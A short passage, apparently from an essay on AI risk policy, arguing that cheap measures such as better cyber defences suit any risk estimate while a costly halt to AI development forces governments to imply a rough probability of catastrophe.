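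They recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates, including a negligible one. Better defences against cyberattacks, for example, would be useful at either end of the range. This approach works less well for costly measures such as a long halt to AI development, which would be a terrible mistake if the risk were negligible and might be essential if it were 20%. A government that declines to name a probability still has to decide whether to impose a halt, and its decision will imply a rough estimate of the risk.
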